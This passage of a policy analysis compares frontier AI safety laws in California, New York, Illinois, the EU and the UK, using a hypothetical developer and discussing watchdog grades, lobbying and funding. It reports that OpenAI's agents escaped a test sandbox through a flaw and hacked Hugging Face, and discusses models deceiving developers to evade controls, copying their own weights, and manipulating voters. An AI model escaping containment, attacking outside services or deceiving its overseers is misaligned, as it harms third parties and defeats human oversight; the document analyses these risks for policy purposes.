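OpenAI's promise to halt development became relevant on 7 August, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level, in a forthcoming model called Astra. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

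OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra had also stopped, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest security rules.

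This is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, which critics of voluntary policies had doubted. It is less clear that OpenAI did what its policy required. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI described new security rules but did not say they met that standard, and it had found only that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The information also comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

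OpenAI admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. This gap did not clearly break any promise in OpenAI's legal framework. In the framework's security section, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in a "sandboxed" environment with "restricted egress by default", meaning they cannot freely reach the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in such an environment until they found a flaw in it. OpenAI could therefore argue that the description was true and that the safeguard had failed.

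According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the incident did not fall under SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August that it might have violated older laws on consumer protection and privacy. None of them represents California, New York or Illinois. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and demanded that it stop tests in which it prompts models to carry out advanced attacks. They relied on press reports and did not find that OpenAI had broken a law.

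Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, argued that attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI on such decisions. If so, the attorneys general might be able to act without relying on SB 53.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers had not considered that a model could be dangerous before release. A critic named Kimura told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews would create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. However, most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. If the new duty had the same limit, most start-ups would be exempt.

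### What California has yet to decide

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, discusses SB 53's first year and treats the law as an experiment whose results depend on decisions California is still making. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later legislation. It calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California should take further ones.

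The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a framework that listed each safeguard with its exact conditions would have settled the argument, but it would also have given OpenAI more commitments that it could violate. California has few ways to demand that detail, because SB 53 does not specify how much a company must write about each topic. New York's new office can make rules, so it may end up setting the level of detail for both states.

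The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents, and raises the question of how officials should sort through what they receive. The Hugging Face attack supports the recommendation, because SB 53 did not require a report of it, although the state learned of it anyway. More information will help only if officials can tell a minor fault from an early warning. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

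The report also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing companies' claims. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. The law does less to provide for verification than to give companies that freedom, since it requires no audit and gives the state no right to test a model. Independent verification also needs qualified people with no stake in the result, and they are in short supply. Two of the report's other contributors moved to AI companies after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the study on which SB 53 drew, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI.

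## The same model and the same incident under EU, US and UK rules

From 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a company that offers one advanced model worldwide may have to satisfy four frontier AI laws, one from the EU and three from US states. The US federal government and the United Kingdom will still depend on the company's consent unless they legislate first. The table compares all six jurisdictions. For the states, it gives the rules for large developers, since smaller ones do not need a framework.

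| | Who is covered | Which risks | Who sees the policy | Is breaking it punishable? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | Only if the breach also infringes the AI Act | AI Office, and normally outside evaluators of the model |
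| California | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and evading control, above a set scale of harm | The public, with redactions | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can sue |
| New York | As in California | As in California | The public, with redactions | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | A new state office, and the Attorney General |
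| Illinois | As in California | As in California | The public, with redactions, and an auditor in full | Yes, from 2028, up to $1 million, then $3 million | A yearly auditor of compliance, and the Attorney General |
| US federal | Nobody by law | National security risks, by agreement | No federal rule | No | CAISI, if the developer agrees |
| UK | Nobody by law | Whatever AISI and the developer agree to test | No British rule | No | AISI, if the developer agrees |

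### Two models and two thresholds

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has revenue of $10 billion a year and offers its models in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. It is 2028, when every duty is in force, and no legislature has changed its law. Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

Its first model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is four times the EU threshold and two-fifths of the American one. Larkfield must notify the European Commission. Unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it also has all four duties in Article 55, and under the Code it must give the AI Office a framework and a model report. The three state laws require nothing of Larkfield, even though its revenue is 20 times their minimum for a large developer, because the revenue test applies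 only to developers that have passed the computing threshold.

Larkfield could pass the threshold without starting a new model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. If Larkfield used another 7 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the first model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws would apply.

Suppose instead that Larkfield leaves the first model alone and trains a second with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This time all four laws apply, and the state duties begin well before release. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so Larkfield needs a published framework on the day training starts. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*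 forbids it to develop or operate the model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. In the EU, Larkfield already has a framework, but it must assess the second model in full and write a new report.

Larkfield's state frameworks need to cover only models above the threshold, so they don't cover the first model. But once Larkfield counts as a frontier developer, California's whistleblower rules protect a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including the first.

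No UK or US federal law requires Larkfield to do anything about either model. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have required Larkfield to report only the second model.

### A theft that hurts nobody

On 3 April Larkfield discovers that criminals have copied the second model's weights. Nobody has been hurt. According to METR, the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, so Larkfield should notify the AI Office by 8 April. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

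Larkfield does not have to report the theft to any of the three states, because their statutes count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Their 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would not require Larkfield to warn anyone even if it learned that the thieves were planning an attack. A California court might read SB 53 less literally, because the law requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes.

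The answer could also be different if the model had copied its own weights. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that is a critical safety incident even without an injury, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the model's conduct shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose that on 1 June Larkfield learns that the thieves have used the model in an attack that injured one person. Larkfield must tell New York and Illinois by 4 June and California by 16 June. The Illinois statute gives 72 hours, although CSIS lists the state with California at 15 days.

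| | Theft, nobody hurt | Theft that leads to an injury | Highest fine for a failure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 days | 5 days for the theft, 15 for serious harm to health, 10 for a death | $300 million |
| California | No duty | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York | No duty | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | No duty | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal and UK | No duty under a frontier AI law | No duty under a frontier AI law | None |

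Other laws, for instance on securities or personal data, might still require Larkfield to disclose the theft.

The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, with turnover of $10 billion, the cap is $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation. The €15 million figure sets the cap only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A small developer that the states exempt from their main duties could therefore face a larger fine in the EU than Larkfield could face in California for one violation.

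The $300 million fine is uncertain because the five-day limit is in the Code, and the Commission can fine Larkfield only for infringing the Act. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition of a serious incident does not mention theft. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a theft with no further consequences does not meet this definition. The Commission might have a stronger case that Larkfield failed in its separate duty to protect the model.

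California could also fine Larkfield over the theft itself if its staff had ignored security measures that it had promised in its framework.

### Large-scale manipulation

In the next case, a political group uses Larkfield's second model to run 100,000 fake accounts, which hold private conversations with 3 million voters in the week before an election. The model infers each voter's fears and exploits them in the conversation. Nobody is injured and no property is lost.

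Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so Larkfield had to set tiers for it and test the model before release. The Act's *Recital 110*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports this by counting "negative effects on democratic processes" among the possible systemic risks. If the campaign broke laws protecting fundamental rights, Larkfield might also have to report it within 15 days. The result would be the same if the group had used the first model, which was also above the EU threshold.

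Under the state laws, Larkfield could leave manipulation out of its framework. The campaign does not fit any of the three kinds of conduct in the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and it falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Election law may apply to the group that ran the campaign, but it does not require Larkfield to test for the danger in advance.

Manipulation for money is a closer case. If the model spread false rumours that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the loss would not count, because all three statutes exclude falls in the value of equity. If the model, without human supervision, tricked a million people into sending it $1,100 each, the $1.1 billion loss might count, because the statutes cover "theft by false pretense", but only if a court accepted a million small frauds as a single incident.

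### Did the EU export its rules?

The laws differ in which companies and harms they cover, but they use much the same method. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary texts and found four elements in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes some version of it, assesses its models' risks and reduces those risks.

One explanation is the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for how the EU's large market leads companies and other governments to adopt its rules. The chairs of the Code hoped for something like this, and their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website called the safety chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". CSET thought it might shape expectations worldwide.

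CSIS argues instead that the texts developed together, because many of the same people worked on them between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and began chairing a working group on the Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report behind SB 53 and was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. State legislators coordinated with one another, and the same few companies and many of the same civil society groups commented on each text.

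The order of events favours CSIS on the method. Anthropic published its first scaling policy and Wiener published his outline bill in September 2023, more than a year before the first draft of the Code. SB 1047 would have made such a policy compulsory when EU law still contained nothing about one. The idea therefore cannot have originated in the EU, although drafts of the Code may have encouraged later bills.

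California, New York and Illinois took none of the distinctive features of European law, such as the lower threshold, the risk of manipulation or the duty to give a regulator the full policy, so they probably weren't importing it. New York and Illinois instead copied California, and took its injury condition for stolen weights word for word. A separate bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered in 2026 did borrow from Europe. It would have let a developer meet one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act. The Illinois law that passed accepts only federal standards as a substitute.

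The export account explains companies' behaviour better. OpenAI's joint framework for California and the EU covers manipulation, which the company might have left out if the EU had not required it. But the framework also uses California's figure of 50 deaths, so the EU was not the only influence on it.

Company practice also shaped the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists passages from companies' published documents alongside each safety measure in the third draft. CSIS sees this as evidence of a great deal of alignment. That is consistent with the drafters having started from existing company practice, though by then the companies had also been able to read two earlier drafts.

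CSIS's account also has a gap, because the same people working on several texts shows only that ideas could have travelled between them, not that any particular idea did. The overlap also can't explain why the laws differ, since Bengio and Bommasani worked on both sides of the Atlantic and the laws still cover different models and harms.

The method was easier to agree on than the scope because the largest developers already had frameworks, and legislators who did not know which tests to prescribe could require companies to describe their own. The scope determines which companies must comply and which harms they are accountable for, so each set of institutions defined it differently.

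### Why the scope differs

The EU built its AI Act on product-safety law, under which authorities can order a dangerous toy off the market whether a large or a small company made it. The Act treats models similarly. The Commission can order a recall, and the systemic-risk duties apply regardless of a company's revenue, though the Code allows small firms to comply in simpler ways. The Act's first article lists what the law protects, including health, safety, democracy and the environment. Manipulating voters is an obvious threat to democracy, but a definition based on deaths and destroyed property would not cover it.

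The Code is also more cautious about uncertain dangers. It invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess, while SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". The Code justifies early record-keeping because information about the causes of an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices it. The same reasoning supports reporting a theft before anyone is hurt.

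Bargaining also shaped European law, and led to discrimination being removed from the risks that companies must address under the Code. But the drafters were negotiating how to carry out a law that already protected fundamental rights. In California, Wiener had to win votes and a governor's signature for each duty, after a stricter bill had failed.

In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the injury condition among the late concessions to opponents. The revenue test has a similar history, since the committee proposed it in its July analysis to spare smaller start-ups. Fixed fines are also easy to bargain down. New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

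Once California had settled on a text, other states had good reason to copy it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. But copying also carries California's concessions, such as the injury condition, into New York and Illinois law. Any state would find it hard to add manipulation, since companies would probably challenge a rule about persuasive speech under the US Constitution.

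Britain has not had to decide which models and risks to cover because it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. AISI can agree to test Larkfield's first model whether or not it meets a computing threshold, and could study manipulation if both sides were willing. The chairs of the Code praised AISI's recruitment of leading experts and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The US government's CAISI works in much the same way but focuses on national security.

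This flexibility is useful for research but less useful after a theft. AISI could not make Larkfield report the theft or explain how the thieves got in, and the UK Government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI is voluntary.

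## Campaign groups, evaluators and funders, 2023 to 2026

Non-profit groups worked on frontier AI safety policies at every stage from the first company drafts to the state laws. Some helped write policies or bills, some graded the companies, and some campaigned for stricter rules than any legislature has passed. Most are far smaller than the companies they deal with. Encode, which has sponsored four California bills on frontier AI, had three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

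### Writing policies, bills and codes

After helping Anthropic with its first policy, METR became the main source of comparisons between companies. It collects the companies' policies, including nine versions of Anthropic's, on its page *Published company policies*. METR states there that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it, and offers to advise any company considering one. It also provides a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code, so by then METR's advice and the law were influencing each other. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for the companies' employees what the EU and California require and how the law protects whistleblowers.

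In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps draft the text and organises support. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project.

Encode and the Secure AI Project are now asking for much more. Together with California's Attorney General, they sponsor AB 1 and SB 27, which legislators introduced on 7 December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Under AB 1, the state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, so Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could not choose a lenient one. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 27, the same office could limit the computing power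 that companies use for frontier AI research and require them to use a minimum share of it to reduce risk.

The Future Society and SaferAI, a research organisation founded by Siméon Campos, were among the many participants in drafting the EU Code. The chairs and vice-chairs had far more control over the text. They included researchers from universities and policy institutes, such as Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

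British campaigners lobbied individual parliamentarians. In August 2025 PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. By December 2025 ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful systems, but a year later the government still opposed a law.

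### How watchdogs graded the companies

Companies faced no regulatory penalty for ignoring the Seoul commitments, but watchdogs could embarrass them. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing a policy, The Midas Project (2025) released grades for the 16 original signatories, based mainly on what their policies committed them to do. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. The group found that even OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies had vague thresholds that left out some risks.

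The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies 35 questions, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

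| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Low grades in this domain reduce the overall grades. Without this domain, Anthropic would have averaged about a B-.

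The reviewers also made specific criticisms that a regulator could follow up. For example, they could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, but the institute was still telling them to publish a full safety framework almost 17 months after the deadline.

Some of the indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that manages its risks well could still lose credit on both.

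The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which had a bitter dispute with OpenAI in 2025. She could have affected the result only slightly. If four reviewers graded each domain and she marked OpenAI a full letter too low in all six, OpenAI's score would fall by 0.25 points, less than the 0.38-point gap between it and Anthropic.

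According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection is reasonable for the indicator on whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a full framework, which an open-weight developer can publish as easily as any other.

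The institute acknowledges the larger problem that reviewers depend mostly on what companies disclose and cannot check whether it is true. A company may score badly because it keeps careful work secret, or better than it deserves because it describes careless work well. Grades can therefore pressure a company to publish, but they are a poor substitute for an evaluator with access to the model.

### Which clauses can be traced to a group?

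Many groups claim some credit for the frontier AI laws. Such a claim is most convincing if the group made its proposal first, the legal text closely resembles that proposal, and documents connect the two.

SB 53's requirement to describe capability thresholds comes closest to meeting this standard. Companies adopted METR's idea of "limits" in their policies, and an Assembly committee took it from the OpenAI and Google passages quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The statute includes the idea but not METR's expectation that outsiders would be able to push companies to improve.

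| Provision | Earlier proposal | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in SB 53 | METR's "limits", 2023 | Influence, through company policies and the California report |
| Yearly audit in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 | The California report's call for outside assessment, and New York's bill | Influence by academics and another state. The sponsors' bill had no audit until the committee added one |
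| Ban on false statements about compliance in SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 | A close match, but with a company's proposal, and Wiener published his main amendments within days of it |
| Measurable risk tiers in the EU Code | Campos's essay of October 2023 | A resemblance, and SaferAI's presence during the drafting |
| Worldwide limit on training compute | ControlAI's plan of October 2023 | No influence on any law so far |

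Legislators later removed the audit requirement from SB 53, and CSIS reports that New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. The sponsors in California could help get a bill introduced and passed, but they could not protect every clause from legislators who needed votes.

Most of the evidence on the EU Code shows only that groups took part. The Code's measurable tiers resemble part of what Campos had asked for, and he helped Stelling and colleagues compare the third draft with company practice. Neither fact shows that he or SaferAI changed a particular sentence, and companies that wanted flexible wording also took part.

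### Lobbying, election money and subpoenas

The companies had more ways to influence legislation, but they wanted different things. According to a Future of Life Institute survey of their positions, OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to exempt models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had publicly supported SB 1047.

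Companies often left open opposition to trade associations. TechNet, which represents Google and others, opposed SB 53, arguing that it was too broad and could expose trade secrets. Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this lobbying, but the positions are mostly public.

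OpenAI's main request on SB 53, made in a letter to Governor Newsom, was that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU Code. OpenAI had done both. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their safety framework, and only in some cases, so Californians might never have seen OpenAI's. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Goldman that the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

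The final version of SB 53 accepts a federal standard only for incident reports and does not accept the EU Code. OpenAI may have contributed to the clause on incident reports, but it did not get the exemption it wanted. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

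In August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company also subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his legal battle with OpenAI over its plan to restructure. Calvin said OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53, and he accused it of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also received a subpoena, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

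Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had not fully disclosed who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing the group. It could fairly ask this of an organisation that had intervened in the case, but it did not need every message about a state bill to find out. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Encode said that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

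The subpoenas did not silence either group. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to speak publicly, because he did not want the dispute to overshadow the bill. The following February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law. The burden on a small organisation is still considerable, since each demand takes up the time of a few people who would otherwise be working on legislation.

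People and companies that build or finance frontier models also put money into elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee named Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026.

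### Do many groups amount to one voice?

Kwon's question about Encode's funding is part of a wider complaint about who funds AI safety work. Much of the money comes from a few donors, especially Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which has funded both the Center for AI Safety and GovAI. A legislator who hears from five groups with the same donor may believe that they reached the same conclusion independently.

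The groups also share people and methods. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks with indicators and evidence from SaferAI. Campos helped Stelling and colleagues score company frameworks in 2025. Both assessments ranked Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the graders had worked independently.

Defenders of the groups can point out that they disagree, often in public. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended conditional pauses, while ControlAI attacked the scaling policies that contained them. The California sponsors also have different backgrounds; Economic Security California Action, for example, works mainly on incomes and corporate power. Companies, too, speak through several organizations, as Meta did in New York. Shared funding is a good reason to give less weight to the number of groups that sign a letter,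 but it is weaker evidence that a donor dictated what they wrote. Each group could help address that suspicion by publishing its funders.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Another objection is that campaigners who focus on catastrophe draw attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and fraud. Representative Zoe Lofgren made this criticism of SB 1047 in 2024. It has some support, since SB 53 covers only very large-scale harm and the drafters of the EU Code removed discrimination from the list of compulsory risks.

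The reply is that legislatures can deal with several subjects at once. Newsweek reports that on the day California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27, Assembly member Chris Ward introduced one bill to stop companies selling sensitive personal data and another to protect workers' data. This shows that a narrow frontier law need not prevent other laws, though bills on catastrophic risk may still leave less room for other subjects, because a legislature's time and a governor's willingness to sign bills are limited.

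Nine of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators concern current harms, and in 2026 the institute added military use and companies' handling of serious incidents. It concedes that the safety benchmarks and documented incidents it relies on probably understate the damage, because they miss much of the effect on mental health, education and the environment. Those harms are also hard to fit into a frontier AI safety policy, which depends on testing a model before it causes damage. Rules on how people use AI are likely to work better for many of these harms than another section in a company's framework.

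### Working with the companies

METR faces the opposite charge, that it made self-regulation respectable by helping companies write their policies. Its defenders can answer that its comparisons showed which companies had left out thresholds or conditions for stopping, and that the companies' critics have used those comparisons. Both the charge and the defence can be true. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed while milder ones that resembled industry practice became law. METR had helped create that practice. Without it, legislators might have had no acceptable compromise to adopt, or they might have demanded more.

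People also move between the groups, the companies and the government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on how California should carry out SB 53, has the best record of this. It lists 18 lead writers, contributors and advisers, and discloses that six changed jobs during or after their work on it.

| Person | Work on the report | Now at |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writing group | Anthropic |
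| Dean Ball | Advisory group | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Writing group | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writing group | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | Writing group | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Writing group | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Two of the 18 joined companies that the law regulates, two joined a major funder, and one joined the agency that receives the companies' incident reports. Samwald and colleagues also list Ziosi as a vice-chair for the EU Code's safety chapter, so Ziosi helped write European rules and then advised California.

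The moves do not prove that anyone softened the report, which called for fuller incident reporting and stronger outside evaluation, both of which would mean more work for the companies. But an expert who may want a job at Anthropic next year has a reason not to propose something Anthropic would strongly oppose, and nobody can see the proposals an author left out. However, the agency needs staff who understand frontier models, and few such people exist outside the companies and the groups around them. Disclosure, as in the Carnegie report, lets readers take the connection into account. A waiting period before authors join a regulated company would be a stronger safeguard, but it might also discourage experts from advising the state.

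### The November 2026 statement

By late 2026 some groups had turned against Anthropic, which many of their own gradings had placed first. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

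The listed signatories include leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, the Midas Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also include opponents of most AI regulation, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described the center as joining this coalition. A week later, the center said in its newsletter that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*).

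The coalition is broad partly because its wording is loose. The signatories object that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which appeals to people who think it wants rules that hurt its rivals. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center, in its announcement, also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Campaigners for and against stricter laws could both sign, though they would want Anthropic to change in opposite directions.

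The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, since in February it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. But it did not make that change "quietly", as they claim, because it announced and explained it. The Future of Life Institute had found in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. The signatories single out Anthropic because, they argue, it is the only one that sells itself as an AI safety company.

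The low opinion of Anthropic is compatible with its high ranking. The institute graded companies against an absolute standard, and Anthropic's C+ overall and D+ for existential safety hardly suggest that the institute considered it safe. Readers who looked only at the ranking could miss this, a risk for any watchdog that grades companies against one another. Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount ever.

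The roughly one hundred names displayed with the statement include nobody identified as working for METR, Encode, SaferAI or the Secure AI Project. This does not mean that people at these groups disagreed with it, and some may be among the other signatories. But these groups depend more on cooperation with AI companies than the groups that led the campaign against Anthropic, which had less to lose by breaking with it. METR needs access to companies' models, and sponsors of a bill benefit when a large developer supports it, as Anthropic supported SB 53.
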